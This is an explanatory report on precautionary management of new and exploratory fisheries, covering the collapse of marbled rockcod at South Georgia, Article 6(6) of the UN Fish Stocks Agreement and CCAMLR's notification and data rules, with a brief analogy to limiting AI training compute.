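# Cautious measures for new and exploratory fisheries, and whether they suit AI training

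## Why fisheries grow faster than knowledge of the fish

A new fishery targets a species or area that nobody has fished before, or uses a method that nobody has tried, so almost no data exist on its effects. International law requires states to keep such a fishery small, report data from it, and let it grow only once scientists can assess those effects. The duty appears in Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995, and its most developed form is the Antarctic rule for new and exploratory fisheries. Governments adopted both after fleets had repeatedly depleted fish populations that nobody had yet measured.

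A stock is a population of one species that fisheries managers manage as a unit, such as the marbled rockcod around one island. A stock assessment is a statistical estimate of how large the stock is and how much fleets can catch without depleting it. Managers use the assessment to set a catch limit, which caps the tonnage, or an effort limit, which caps the amount of fishing, such as the number of vessels or days at sea. By-catch is whatever a vessel catches while fishing for something else.

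Coastal states set these limits in their own waters, which today reach up to 200 nautical miles from shore. No single state has authority over all vessels on the high seas beyond. A ship there answers to its flag state, the country that registers it, so if one flag state limits its own ships, other countries' ships can still catch the fish. States have therefore set up regional fisheries bodies, which agree binding fishing rules for a sea area or a group of stocks. In the Southern Ocean, this body is the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose founding convention entered into force in 1982. It cannot impose rules on its members. CCAMLR (2001) explains in a booklet on its own work that members negotiate until they agree, and each then has to implement and enforce the result.

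### Evidence that comes from fishing

Nobody can count all the fish on an unfished ground, but scientists can estimate the stock by towing a net for a fixed time at many points and scaling up the catch. These surveys are expensive and the estimates are rough. Collins, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Demersal fish survey around South Georgia and Shag Rocks*, made 78 half-hour trawls in the standard part of their survey and estimated the local mackerel icefish at 64,964 tonnes. The lower 95% confidence bound was 26,958 tonnes, about two-fifths of that estimate, even though scientists have surveyed this shelf regularly since 1987.

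Much of the remaining evidence comes from the fishery itself. The simplest method assumes that the catch per hour of trawling is proportional to the tonnage of fish present. If removing *C* tonnes lowers the catch rate by a fraction *f*, the stock at the start held about *C*/*f* tonnes. For example, if a catch of 1,000 tonnes cuts the rate by a tenth, the initial stock was about 10,000 tonnes. With a stock of 500,000 tonnes, the same catch would cut the rate by only 0.2%, too little to notice in a logbook. So the method works best once the fleet has already noticeably reduced the stock. It is also unreliable when fish gather in dense schools, because the catch rate can stay high even as the number of schools falls.

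A more elaborate technique, virtual population analysis, estimates past fish numbers from the ages of the fish caught. For each year-class (the fish spawned in one year), the analyst adds up all the fish the fleet ever caught and allows for natural deaths to work out how many must have been alive. The estimates are most reliable for year-classes that have already passed through the fishery and least reliable for the current stock. To start the calculation, the analyst has to supply a death rate from fishing for the latest year, usually from earlier years or a survey, but a new fishery has no earlier years to draw on.

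A fleet can cross an ocean in weeks. Miller, Sabourenkov and Ramm write in *CCAMLR's approach to managing Antarctic marine living resources* that, ideally, all the information needed for sustainable fishing would be in place before commercial fishing began, so that scientists could compare the stock before and after. But they add that fleets often exploit or even overexploit new fisheries before anyone has collected that information. The same thing happened in the Southern Ocean long before trawlers arrived. Sealers, and then whalers, would find an animal, hunt it at full scale until it was scarce, and switch to another.

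### Marbled rockcod around South Georgia

Marbled rockcod (*Notothenia rossii*), which lives on the shelf around the sub-Antarctic island of South Georgia, was the first major target of industrial fishing in the Southern Ocean (Bista, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *The genome sequence of the marbled rockcod, Notothenia rossii Richardson, 1844*). The young spend around five years in coastal waters before they approach maturity and move offshore, so a stock that loses its adults cannot replace them quickly.

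CCAMLR's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group on Fish Stock Assessment* (1986) lists the catches that states reported from the island:

| Season | Marbled rockcod catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1969/70 | 399,704 |
| 1970/71 | 101,558 |
| 1971/72 | 2,738 |
| 1972/73 to 1974/75 | none reported |
| 1975/76 | 10,753 |
| 1976/77 | 8,365 |
| 1977/78 | 2,192 |
| 1978/79 | 2,137 |
| 1979/80 | 24,897 |
| 1980/81 | 1,651 |
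| 1981/82 | 1,100 |
| 1982/83 | 866 |
| 1983/84 | 3,022 |
| 1984/85 | 1,891 |

The first two seasons account for 89% of the total catch in the table. By the third season, the catch had fallen below 1% of the first season's. The working group called this an extreme form of pulse fishing, in which the fleet took several years of accumulated natural production in a season or two. Anyone who looked only at the 1969/70 statistics would have seen a very rich ground, and could not have told how much of the catch came from the stock's yearly growth and how much from fish accumulated in earlier years.

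Analysis came much later. The Soviet Union had length measurements from the first season, but the working group's inventory of data shows no biomass estimate for the stock before 1977, seven years after the peak. *Estimates of fish stock biomass around South Georgia in January/February 1985* (Kock, 1985) estimated the remaining stock from a bottom trawl survey. In 1986 the group used that survey to anchor a virtual population analysis and concluded that the stock was at only a few percent of its initial biomass. The number of two-year-olds had also fallen, from about 8.6 million in the 1973 year-class to about 1.5 million in the 1981 year-class. The group put the replacement yield, the catch that would leave the stock no smaller at the end of a season than at the start, at one or two thousand tonnes. Ships were already taking about that much, so even the small catches at the bottom of the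 table were probably enough to stop the stock from rebuilding.

CCAMLR then closed the fishery through *Conservation Measure 32-06* (1985), which prohibits directed fishing for marbled rockcod around South Georgia and requires vessels fishing for other species to keep their by-catch of it low enough for the stock to replenish itself. Almost twenty years later, Kock, Belchier and Jones (2004), in *Is the attempt to estimate the biomass of Antarctic fish*, could point to no survey that indicated a substantial recovery, and they doubted that the surveys could have detected one. The species crowds into a few places, including a horseshoe-shaped underwater canyon southeast of the island. Most half-hour hauls brought up less than 50 kilograms while one or two brought up half a tonne or more, so an average over such hauls is close to meaningless.

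The first good news came in 2021, when Hollyman, Hill and colleagues, in *A long road to recovery*, used thirty years of trawl surveys to show a sustained increase in the stock that began two decades after the ban. They thought the stock was unlikely to return to its estimated level before fishing. In slides for the Government of South Georgia & the South Sandwich Islands' *SGSSI MPA Review Science Symposium* (2023), members of the same team described the stock as recovering since 2005 but "still nowhere near pre-exploitation biomass". A year later, Bista and colleagues wrote that populations were still struggling to recover. These judgements are broadly consistent, because the stock is growing from a very low base, more than fifty years after two seasons of heavy fishing. CCAMLR (2024) now lists the species among the by-catch of the local icefish fishery, with its own limit.

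The starting point is uncertain. States reported the early catches as unidentified bottom-living fish. Specialists widely accept that most were marbled rockcod, but the species mix is not known as exactly as the figure of 399,704 tonnes implies. It is also unclear whether the stock was at a normal level in 1969. The symposium slides raise this question and suggest that a growing population of fur seals may have delayed the recovery by eating young rockcod. Sealers had hunted fur seals until they were scarce, so the rockcod may have been unusually plentiful when the trawlers arrived. The evidence for this is thin, since young rockcod are seldom found in the seals' diet, and Kock and colleagues thought that predators were unlikely to play a major role. The question can't be settled because nobody measured the stock before the fishing began.

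South Georgia was not an isolated case. Off Elephant Island, near the Antarctic Peninsula, fleets reported catching 18,763 tonnes of marbled rockcod in 1979/80. Kock and colleagues compare this catch with an estimate, published in 1985, of 15,663 tonnes for the entire stock there in 1977/78. The estimate was evidently too low, and it was published years after the fleets had taken most of the adults. Nobody reported a catch of the species there again. On the Kerguelen Plateau in the southern Indian Ocean, fleets took about 152,000 tonnes of the related grey rockcod between 1971 and 1978. *Population dynamics and spatial structure of the grey rockcod* (Maschette, Burch and colleagues, 2024) describes the outcome as commercial extinction. This happened before France and Australia had declared the fishing zones that would have let them set limits.

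### Between a ban and open access

The general response to cases like these in fisheries law is the precautionary approach. Under it, managers must not use a lack of information as a reason to delay protective measures, and the less they know, the more cautious their limits must be. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Conserving Southern Ocean ecosystems* adds that high-seas fishing must not expand faster than the ability to manage it.

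CCAMLR's convention requires members to prevent, or minimise the risk of, ecosystem changes that are not potentially reversible over two or three decades. The damage to marbled rockcod has already lasted far longer than that, although it predates the convention.

Much of the science on a fish stock depends on fishing, so caution alone does not tell a manager whether to forbid fishing on an unfished stock until the science is done. At Kerguelen, for example, France closed the spawning grounds of the marbled rockcod in winter from 1983. This reduced the catch but, as CCAMLR's working group noted, also broke the most representative series of catch rates. The group could not tell from the remaining data whether the stock was recovering, and it suggested annual experimental fishing on the same spawning grounds. Research surveys can continue under a ban, and the working group thought their results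 were the most useful data. But somebody has to pay for ships that sell little or no fish, and at South Georgia it took a generation for surveys to show a trend.

Open access produces catches at once, but managers learn about the stock only after it has declined, if they learn about it at all. Between 1978/79 and 1984/85, Soviet vessels took more than 115,000 tonnes of a small rockcod, *Notothenia guentheri*, near Shag Rocks, west of South Georgia. In 1986 the working group still lacked the information to attempt an assessment. Managers learn from fishing only if crews record what they catch, where and with how much effort, and if scientists see the records in time to change the next season's limit.

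A small, observed fishery is the middle course. Managers set a catch limit that the stock could sustain even if its size were at the low end of the plausible range, and they require vessels to collect data in return for access. If the stock might be anywhere from 20,000 to 200,000 tonnes, a limit of 400 tonnes removes at most 2% of it. The crews' records show where the fish live, how old they are and when they spawn, and managers raise the limit only when an assessment supports it.

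A catch too small to harm the stock is often too small to show how large the stock is, so a cautious fishery may run for years without settling that question. The catch limit must also be high enough to cover the cost of the voyage, or no vessel will come and nobody will learn anything. Fisheries vary greatly in how much information a small catch provides and how long states will wait for it.

Artificial intelligence may pose a similar problem. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Its size, called training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A new AI paradigm is a way of building or training models so different from established methods that experience with earlier models is a poor guide to the risks. Developers learn what a model can do largely by training and testing it, much as managers learn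 about a stock by fishing it. Developers can also start a far larger run before anyone has finished studying the last one. Could governments limit AI training in the same way, by holding runs at a new scale or under a new paradigm close to the size needed to learn their effects, and raising the limit only when evidence supports it?

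## Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states control over the fish in their own zones and obliges all states to cooperate in conserving fish on the high seas. It contains no rule on new fisheries, but states adopted one in 1995 as Article 6(6) of the UN Fish Stocks Agreement. *The International Regulation of New and Exploratory Fisheries* (Caddell, 2016) describes the article as the first formal recognition of such fisheries in a global fisheries instrument. The idea came from the Antarctic, where CCAMLR had begun to regulate new fishing in 1989. Caddell's *Regulating New Fisheries* recounts that CCAMLR was developing its approach while diplomats negotiated the global treaty.

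### The paragraph clause by clause

Article 6 (United Nations, 1995) applies the precautionary approach to fishing in general, and its sixth paragraph sets out how to apply it to new or exploratory fisheries. States first adopt cautious measures and keep them until the data allow an assessment. They then replace them with measures based on that assessment, and the new measures may let the fishery grow.

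States must adopt the first measures "as soon as possible", a binding obligation with a vague deadline. If vessels start fishing in March and the regional body sets a limit at its annual meeting in November, it would be hard to show a breach. That delay would matter little in a slow fishery, but at South Georgia the first season accounted for 71% of all the marbled rockcod that states reported up to 1984/85, so a limit adopted promptly after that season would have come after most of that catch had been taken.

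The measures must include catch limits and effort limits. Having both is useful because they fail in different ways. A catch limit of 400 tonnes allows the fleet to take 2% of a stock of 20,000 tonnes but only 0.2% of a stock of 200,000 tonnes, so its effect depends on the size of the stock, which nobody knows. An effort limit allows the fleet to take a roughly fixed share. If one day's fishing removes a fraction *q* of the fish present, then *E* days remove about *qE* of the stock, as long as that product is small. With *q* at 0.01% and a limit of 200 days, the fleet takes about 2% of either stock. But *q* is also uncertain in a new fishery, and it rises as crews learn the ground or buy better equipment. States can also add other measures, such as closed areas or observers on board.

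These first measures have no expiry date and stay in force until there are enough data to assess the fishery's impact on "the long-term sustainability of the stocks". A fishery that yields no data should therefore stay small indefinitely, which gives anyone who wants a larger fishery a reason to want the data.

This condition is met once an assessment is possible, even if the result is unfavourable. It concerns only the stocks, so damage to the seabed is not clearly part of the test for ending the first phase. Articles 5 and 6(3) separately require states to study and limit such effects.

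Once an assessment is possible, states must base their measures on it. The new limits can be stricter than the old ones, for instance if the stock turns out to be small. They have to allow for "gradual development" only "if appropriate", so supplying data does not give a state the right to expand its fishery. The treaty sets no rate for this development. Growth of 5% a year would surely qualify, and a government could argue that doubling the catch every few years does too.

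### What the text leaves open

The agreement doesn't define "new" or "exploratory". Caddell notes that some regional bodies use the two words interchangeably, while CCAMLR uses them for successive stages. It is unclear whether a fishery is new if it restarts after a thirty-year gap, or if the fleet moves 200 miles along the same underwater ridge.

Article 6(6) also gives no number or formula for a cautious limit. Elsewhere, Article 6 refers states to an annex with guidelines on reference points, which are levels of stock size or fishing pressure that trigger action. Where information is poor, states must set provisional reference points, which they may borrow from similar, better-known stocks. This helps somewhat, but a reference point set as a share of the unfished stock is of little use without an estimate of the unfished stock's size.

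The article also gives no test for when data are sufficient. One scientist might attempt a rough assessment after three seasons of catch rates, while another would want a decade of surveys. Estimates of mackerel icefish around South Georgia still have a wide margin of error after decades of surveys, so the word "sufficient" can hardly require precise estimates.

The treaty also does not specify who decides when the data are sufficient. The duty falls on states, which are supposed to work through regional bodies. Article 10 requires them to obtain and evaluate scientific advice through those bodies, but the governments that decide what to do with the advice include those whose fleets want to fish.

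Article 6(6) makes a fishery's growth depend on data but does not require anyone to collect them. Article 5(j) requires states to collect and share timely, complete and accurate data on vessel positions, catches and effort. Under Article 6(6) alone, a government could set a low limit, collect no data and still comply.

The largest gap in Article 6(6) is that it does not expressly require a state to announce a new fishery, or to assess its likely effects before the first vessel sails. The closest requirement is in Article 8(2), under which states must consult in good faith and without delay when someone is developing a new fishery for stocks the agreement covers. Any interested state can request these consultations, but only if it knows about the fishery. During the consultations, states must observe the agreement and act in good faith, though vessels need not stay in port.

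Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid, because the agreement covers both fast-growing tuna and deep-sea fish that take decades to mature, and no single number could suit both. But the agreement could have defined "new" and included a duty to notify, since neither depends on a fish's biology.

### Which stocks, waters and states

The agreement covers straddling stocks, which live both in a coastal state's zone and in the high seas next to it, and highly migratory stocks such as tunas. Most of its provisions apply only on the high seas, but under Article 3, Articles 6 and 7 also apply inside national zones.

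| Where the fish live | Does Article 6(6) apply? |
|---|---|
| In a national zone and the adjacent high seas | Yes, on both sides of the boundary |
| Across wide areas of ocean, as tunas do | Yes, inside and outside national zones |
| Only on the high seas | Not formally |
| Only within one country's zone | No |
| On or under the seabed of a continental shelf, as clams do | No |

A coastal state must start cautiously when it opens a new fishery on its side of a straddling stock. It keeps its sovereign rights over the fish there, and the agreement applies "subject to the different legal regimes" inside and outside national jurisdiction. Article 7 requires the measures on the two sides to be compatible. If the states can't agree on compatible measures within a reasonable time, any of them can start dispute settlement and ask a court or tribunal for provisional measures in the meantime.

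The gap in the agreement's coverage of high-seas stocks has partly closed in practice. A study published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found that the founding treaties of several regional bodies already extend part of the agreement to stocks that live only on the high seas. The study found no scientific reason to treat these stocks differently from straddling stocks.

The gap inside national zones matters more for cases like South Georgia. Marbled rockcod stay on the shelf around one island, well within 200 nautical miles of it, so Article 6(6) would probably not cover them. Their protection depends on CCAMLR and the local government. The United States has a similar gap in its own waters, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2015), which campaign for stricter controls. They complained that crews could use new equipment, enter new waters and catch new species before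 the regional fishery councils had considered the consequences.

As another FAO study points out, a treaty can't impose obligations on states that have not accepted it. The United Nations' *Review Conference on the Agreement for the Implementation of the Provisions* (2023) records the conference president's count of 35 more parties to the agreement than in 2006. Article 8(4) is meant to address states that haven't joined by reserving access to a regulated stock for states that join the regional body or agree to apply its rules. But it doesn't bind those outside the agreement, so a company could try to avoid the rule by registering its ship in one of those countries, unless that country belongs to the regional body.

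### The voluntary code and the rule for bottom fishing

FAO's members adopted the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries in the same year, and its paragraph 7.5.4 is almost identical to Article 6(6), with "should" in place of "shall". The code is voluntary but much wider in scope. It covers fisheries everywhere, including those inside a single country's waters, so it applies to the marbled rockcod and the clams, and it is addressed to fishing companies as well as governments. Under paragraph 8.4.7 of the code, states should also assess the disturbance to habitats before fleets introduce new gear to an area on a commercial scale, a step that Article 6(6) does not include.

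The UN General Assembly later asked for prior assessment of bottom fishing. Bottom trawls and, to a lesser extent, other gear that touches the seabed can destroy cold-water corals and sponges, which fisheries law classes as vulnerable marine ecosystems. In resolution 61/105 of 2006, the Assembly called on states and regional bodies to assess whether bottom fishing would seriously harm these ecosystems, and to prevent the harm or refuse permission. In resolution 64/72 of 2009, it explicitly asked states to keep their vessels from bottom fishing until they had done the assessment. Such resolutions do not bind states by themselves and take effect mainly when regional bodies write them into their own rules.

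*Actions taken by States and regional fisheries management organizations and arrangements*, the United Nations Secretary-General's report for the Assembly's 2026 review, describes the rules that several regional bodies now apply to new and exploratory fisheries. In the North Pacific, members must assess any new area before they fish it and publish the result. A 2024 measure for the southern Indian Ocean requires a prior impact assessment for exploratory fisheries and limits their effort, gear and duration. In 2025 the scientific committee there declined to endorse a proposed extension of bottom fishing because the possible harm to vulnerable ecosystems was too uncertain. Article 6(6) would have called for a low limit in response to the same uncertainty.

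Assessing impacts before fishing begins is easier for the seabed than for fish stocks. Scientists can photograph corals before any trawler arrives, and they can predict from depth, temperature and terrain where more are likely to grow. But estimates of a fish stock often depend on records from the fishery itself, as the previous section explained. According to the United Nations report, only three bottom-fishing impact assessments included data on the status of the target stocks, and 36% of deep-sea stocks have an unknown status. The report also cites a 2024 FAO review, which found that states had made much more progress in protecting seabed ecosystems than in managing many of the fish.

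Most of these rules are also less strict for existing fishing than for new fishing. Regional bodies map a "footprint" of areas where fleets have fished before, let fishing continue there, and demand more from anyone who wants to fish outside it. *Background Information on Approaches to Assessment, Monitoring and Management*, a 2009 document from the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO), observed that other regional bodies had focused more on new fisheries than on existing ones. Favouring existing fishing makes agreement easier, because nobody has to stop fishing, but it leaves the areas fished most heavily in the past under the weaker rule. In the north-east Atlantic, scientific advisers concluded in 2024 that the rules had protected vulnerable ecosystems in closed and restricted areas, but they did not have enough evidence to tell whether the rules worked inside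 the existing fishing areas.

Compliance is also incomplete. In the UN General Assembly's *Sustainable fisheries, including through the 1995 Agreement* (2023), member states were still concerned that some deep-sea fishing went ahead even though the earlier resolutions had not been fully implemented.

### How regional bodies have applied the paragraph

Regional bodies have had to fill most of the gaps. The main survey of their work is *Precautionary management and the development of future fishing opportunities* (2018), by Richard Caddell, a specialist in the law of the sea. It collects the law and practice on new and exploratory fisheries. Caddell remarked that scholars had paid very little attention to the rules for the interim stage between the first catch and full commercial management.

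In the 2016 presentation of this research, Caddell found no global definition of a new or exploratory fishery, only regional ones suited to local conditions, and reported that some regional bodies give the subject more priority than others. CCAMLR has by far the most developed system. In the North Atlantic and the south-east Atlantic, the rules for exploratory fishing centre on deep-sea and bottom fishing, so they may do little to regulate a new midwater fishery.

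Caddell also found that few fisheries had moved from exploratory to ordinary management, and that it was unclear what threshold a fishery would have to meet or which rules would apply afterwards. CCAMLR was running seven exploratory fisheries at the time. Some had produced a great deal of data, but Caddell reports that critics complained that others had continued for years while returning relatively little. This shows a weakness in the incentive described above, because a fleet content with a small catch does not need an assessment and Article 6(6) sets no deadline for the data.

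Caddell nevertheless regards the CCAMLR system as the most acceptable model available. The fishing provides at least some data that would not otherwise exist, and legitimate vessels may deter illegal ones. He doubts that a full picture of a stock will ever be possible, which suggests that managers will have to end the exploratory phase on incomplete evidence or never end it. This is a reasonable defence of letting small fisheries continue, but a weaker one of leaving the threshold undefined, since managers could say in advance how much uncertainty they would accept.

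States could have settled these questions when they reviewed the agreement in 2006, 2010, 2016 and 2023. The 2023 conference's recommendation on new or exploratory fisheries closely follows Article 6(6). It repeats the catch and effort limits and the condition of sufficient data, drops the sentence on gradual development, and adds no definition or threshold. Several delegations said that a lack of data made it hard to adopt science-based measures and increased the need for caution, and one thought that existing measures were not precautionary enough in such cases. The conference found that the overall status of straddling and highly migratory stocks had not improved since 2016. It will not resume before 2028.

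Regional rules have continued to develop. In 2016, Caddell listed the southern Indian Ocean only as a place where exploratory rules might apply in future. The region now has a formal framework, dating from 2024. The Mediterranean body has adopted the technical elements of a protocol for exploratory deep-sea bottom fishing.

### New gear in an old fishery

Article 6(6) does not settle whether a fishery counts as new when only the fishing method is new. For example, vessels may have caught a straddling stock on baited hooks for thirty years, under an accepted assessment, before a company sends trawlers to the same ground for the same species.

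A government that wants the trawlers to start at full scale can argue that the fishery isn't new, because the first phase exists to gather enough data on the stock and those data already exist. The opposing argument is that states must be able to assess the impact "of the fisheries", and records from hooks are of little use for assessing the impact of trawls. The second reading fits the purpose of the paragraph better, because a change of gear can undermine both kinds of limit. If a trawler catches five times as much per day as the older vessels, an effort limit of 200 days that used to allow 2% of the stock to be caught now allows about 10%. (A cap on training compute has the same weakness, since better algorithms get more capability from each operation.) A catch limit holds the tonnage steady, but if trawls take half-kilogram fish where hooks took two-kilogram fish, 400 tonnes is 800,000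 fish instead of 200,000, and many may not yet have spawned.

The switch to trawls also sharply increases the catch per day even though the stock is no larger, so an analyst who does not adjust for the new gear will conclude that fish have become more plentiful.

Other parts of the agreement limit the damage if the first reading prevails. Whether or not a fishery is new, states must still be more cautious when information is inadequate, assess the effects of fishing and reduce by-catch. If the trawls touch the seabed on the high seas, the bottom-fishing resolutions call for an assessment first, but this requirement does not apply to midwater gear. When large driftnets, which hang in open water, became a serious problem on the high seas, the UN General Assembly called in 1991 for a worldwide moratorium on that type of gear, rather than states relying on a general rule about novelty. By then,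 fleets were already using driftnets on a large scale.

Some regional bodies have settled the question in their definitions. CCAMLR defines a new fishery partly by fishing method, and the South Pacific treaty covers gear that fleets have not used in a fishery for ten years or more. Managers then have to decide how different a method must be to count as new. Caddell gives the example of Antarctic krill. Some krill vessels pump the catch aboard continuously from a net that stays in the water, while in pair trawling two vessels tow one net. Both are forms of trawling, so neither would count as new under a broad category such as "trawl".

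## The Antarctic rule for new and exploratory fisheries

When governments adopted the UN Fish Stocks Agreement in 1995, CCAMLR already had two rules for new fishing. One requires members to give notice before they start a new fishery. The other keeps the fishery under special limits until scientists can assess it. Both are conservation measures, CCAMLR's term for its binding rules. They fill several of the gaps in Article 6(6) by defining what counts as a new fishery, delaying fishing until scientists have reviewed the plans, and tying the size of the catch to the data the scientists need.

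Miller and colleagues, who worked in CCAMLR's secretariat, trace the rules to advice from a working group in 1989 and from the Scientific Committee in 1990. The Committee gives advice on limits, data and research to the Commission, where the member governments make decisions. The Committee said that certain information is vital for estimating what a new fishery could yield, and that the Commission should consider it before the fishery develops further. The Commission agreed. It also concluded that it needed advance notice of planned fishing, because it could not set limits for a fishery it did not know about.

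In 1991 the Commission adopted Measure 31/X, which requires members to notify it of any new fishery, including one that uses a new technique on a familiar ground. But a fishery stopped being new after a year of fishing, often before scientists had the information they needed to manage it. In 1993 the Commission added Measure 65/XII, which created the category of exploratory fisheries to cover this later period. The two rules became Measures 21-01 and 21-02 in 2002. The exploratory rule has changed often since. The history attached to a superseded version, CCAMLR's *Exploratory Fisheries* (2010), lists fifteen versions between 1993 and 2025.

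### Deliberate depletion of crabs at South Georgia

The first fishery under this approach was for two species of crab, *Paralomis spinosissima* and *Paralomis formosa*. The United States gave notice of it in 1990, for the waters around South Georgia where trawlers had depleted marbled rockcod two decades earlier. In 1992 the Commission adopted a measure that set a conservative catch limit for the crabs and required full reports to the Scientific Committee.

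A low limit alone would have provided little information about the size of the stock. After a workshop in early 1993, the Commission accepted the Scientific Committee's advice to run the fishery as an experiment. Miller and colleagues describe three phases over two seasons. Vessels would first survey where the crabs lived, then deliberately deplete small areas, and later return to fish those areas again.

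In a small area, even a modest catch can noticeably lower the catch rate, and an analyst can use that drop to estimate how many crabs were there originally, as with a trawled fish stock. If pots bring up 20 crabs each at first and 10 each after the crew has removed 5,000, the area originally held about 10,000.

If that patch covers two square kilometres and is typical of a ground of 1,000 square kilometres, the whole ground holds about five million crabs. The experiment has then removed half the crabs in one patch but only 0.1% of the total. The fleet would have to remove 2.5 million crabs to see the same drop in the catch rate across the whole ground.

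The result depends on how typical the patch is, so a survey has to come first. Crews prefer dense patches, and an analyst who scales up from those alone will overestimate the stock. Crabs that walk in from outside also inflate the estimate, because they keep the catch rate up. Returning later shows how quickly the patch refills. If it is still half empty after a season, the crabs probably breed and move slowly, and managers should set a lower catch limit for the whole ground than the count alone would suggest.

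Experimental fishing is expensive for a crew, which has to keep working where the catch is falling. The Commission later changed the requirement to return to the depleted areas. By 2002, a vessel that had completed the experiment did not have to fish experimentally in later seasons. This gave crews a reason to finish the experiment, but nobody had to check those areas over the longer term.

Miller and colleagues report neither the catches nor what the experiment revealed about the crabs. The fishery does not seem to have lasted, since CCAMLR's *Schedule of Conservation Measures in Force 2023/24* (2023) sets limits for toothfish, icefish and krill but contains no measure for crabs. The design is a clear example of how managers can learn by deliberately causing a small amount of damage. It works only if the damage stays within the area the vessel fishes and that area can recover.

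### What counts as a new fishery

The current text of Measure 21-01 dates from 2019, and CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) lists it among the measures that stay in force for 2025/26. It treats a fishery as a combination of a species, a fishing method and one of the numbered areas into which CCAMLR divides the Southern Ocean. The fishery is new if any one of these statements is true:

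- CCAMLR has no results from surveys or exploratory fishing on the stock's distribution, abundance, demography (such as the ages of the fish), identity and potential yield.
- CCAMLR has never received catch and effort data.
- CCAMLR lacks catch and effort data for the last two seasons in which vessels fished.

Whether a fishery counts as new therefore depends on the records CCAMLR holds. A fishery can be decades old and still count as new if its crews never reported their catches. This definition is sensible for a rule meant to address missing information, and it gives members a reason to keep reporting.

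It also settles some of the cases that Article 6(6) leaves open. Trawlers that arrive on a ground where vessels have always used hooks start a new fishery, because CCAMLR has no trawl data from there. A fleet that moves 200 miles along an underwater ridge starts one only if it crosses into another numbered area, so a short trip across a boundary can trigger the rule when a much longer trip within one area does not. A fishery that reopens after thirty years may fall outside the rule if its old records are complete, because the last test applies to the seasons in which vessels fished, however long ago, even though the stock could have changed greatly since then. Miller and colleagues note that the Commission was already discussing in 1996 how to treat closed or lapsed fisheries.

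Bottom trawling on the high seas always counts as a new fishery, whatever data CCAMLR holds, and the Commission must approve it for specific areas before it starts. Neither measure applies to the waters around the Kerguelen, Crozet and Prince Edward Islands, which France and South Africa manage.

Broad gear categories remain a problem for the definition, as with the krill vessels that pump their catch aboard from a net in the water. Measure 21-02 reduces the problem for exploratory fisheries by requiring members to describe their gear in detail. Its examples list "trawl" and "continuous trawl" separately, and the description can include hook spacing or pump capacity. Vessels may then use only the gear the member described, unless the Scientific Committee has approved research that needs a change. Switching to continuous pumping might not count as starting a new fishery, but a crew could not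 switch mid-season without announcing it.

### From notice to permission

Members have to apply again for each season. The calendar leaves time for scientists to read the plans before governments decide on them:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| From April | The secretariat sends members documents and guidance |
| 1 June | Members submit their notifications and plans |
| 1 July | Members pay the notification fee |
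| June to October | Working groups and the Scientific Committee review the plans |
| Late October | The Commission meets and sets limits for the coming season |
| 1 December | The season opens in the Ross Sea |

A notification identifies each vessel and comes with a Fishery Operations Plan. CCAMLR requires the plan to cover the target species, the fishing method, the region and the largest catch the member proposes for the season. The plan must also include what the member knows about the target species' biology, other species the fishing might affect, and similar fisheries elsewhere. Members need to supply only as much of this information as they can. That is reasonable for a little-known fishery, but it makes a thin plan hard to reject.

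The Scientific Committee uses the operations plans to write a Data Collection Plan, which lists the data that vessels must gather and report. In effect, the fishing companies pay for most of the data collection. The plan covers catches, fishing effort, biology and the environment, and sets an annual deadline for members to report. It can direct vessels to particular places to make the data more useful. It should also estimate how long it will take to see how the fished species, and the animals that depend on it, respond to fishing. Members must commit to the plan when they notify, often before the committee has written or updated it.

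Every vessel in an exploratory fishery carries a CCAMLR-designated scientific observer. Vessels also report catch and effort daily, except in the krill fisheries. A vessel on one of CCAMLR's lists of illegal fishing vessels may not take part. Flag states can add their own conditions, and the UK Government's *Guidance on CCAMLR Fisheries* lists further requirements on safety, insurance, compliance and the environment.

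The main sanction bars a member from continuing to fish if it has not submitted the data that the plan requires for the last season in which its vessels fished. The ban lasts until the member has submitted the data and the Scientific Committee has had a chance to review them, so a member that submits just before the next season could still lose part of it. The sanction closes the gap that Article 6(6) leaves on data collection. It is also easy to apply, because the secretariat can check whether a file has arrived without judging the science.

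In October 2025 the Commission added a requirement to Measure 21-02 that operations plans state the vessel's conversion factors and how the operator worked them out. A crew usually removes the head and guts before freezing a fish, then multiplies the weight of the product by a conversion factor to estimate the weight of the fish it caught. If the true factor is 1.7 and the crew uses 1.6, it will report 1,000 tonnes of product as a catch of 1,600 tonnes when it caught 1,700. Errors like this would affect the catch limit and the stock assessment.

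The Commission also enforced the notification deadline that year. Ecuador, which had never notified a fishery before, submitted its notification by 1 June, but the notification named the wrong vessel and lacked a form on the likely harm to vulnerable seabed ecosystems. Ecuador supplied the form two days later. It argued that it had merely updated a notification submitted on time, and it suggested a manual for newcomers. According to CCAMLR, the Commission found a breach of Measure 21-02, and Ecuador's vessel lost the 2025/26 season. An industry group had also alleged that the vessel was linked to a person with a record of illegal fishing, while Ecuador said its checks on the company had found no such links. It is hard to tell whether the Commission would have been as strict about a two-day delay without that allegation.

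The case also showed that the procedure was ambiguous. Measure 21-02 states that the secretariat's annual report should include only notifications that are complete and on time, but Ecuador's late notification still came before the Commission. Some members wanted the secretariat to leave such notifications out in future. Russia thought the secretariat should report the missed deadline and let governments decide. The members didn't agree on a change.

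A more serious ambiguity is whether a member may start a new fishery if the Commission cannot agree on it. Under Measure 21-01, a member may not start until the Scientific Committee has given its advice and the Commission has reviewed it. The Commission "may then take such action as it deems necessary". Except for bottom trawling, the text does not expressly require the Commission's approval, so a member could argue that it may start once the review is over. Miller and colleagues treat any fishery that CCAMLR has not specifically opened as closed, which fits the purpose of the rule better.

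Members currently disagree about a similar gap in an older measure for South Georgia, where they have failed to renew the toothfish limit. Argentina argues that nobody may fish there without an agreed limit. The United Kingdom argues that the lack of a limit does not ban fishing, and its vessels continue to fish. The measure could have prevented this dispute by stating whether fishing may continue when no limit is agreed.

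### Research units, research hauls and tags

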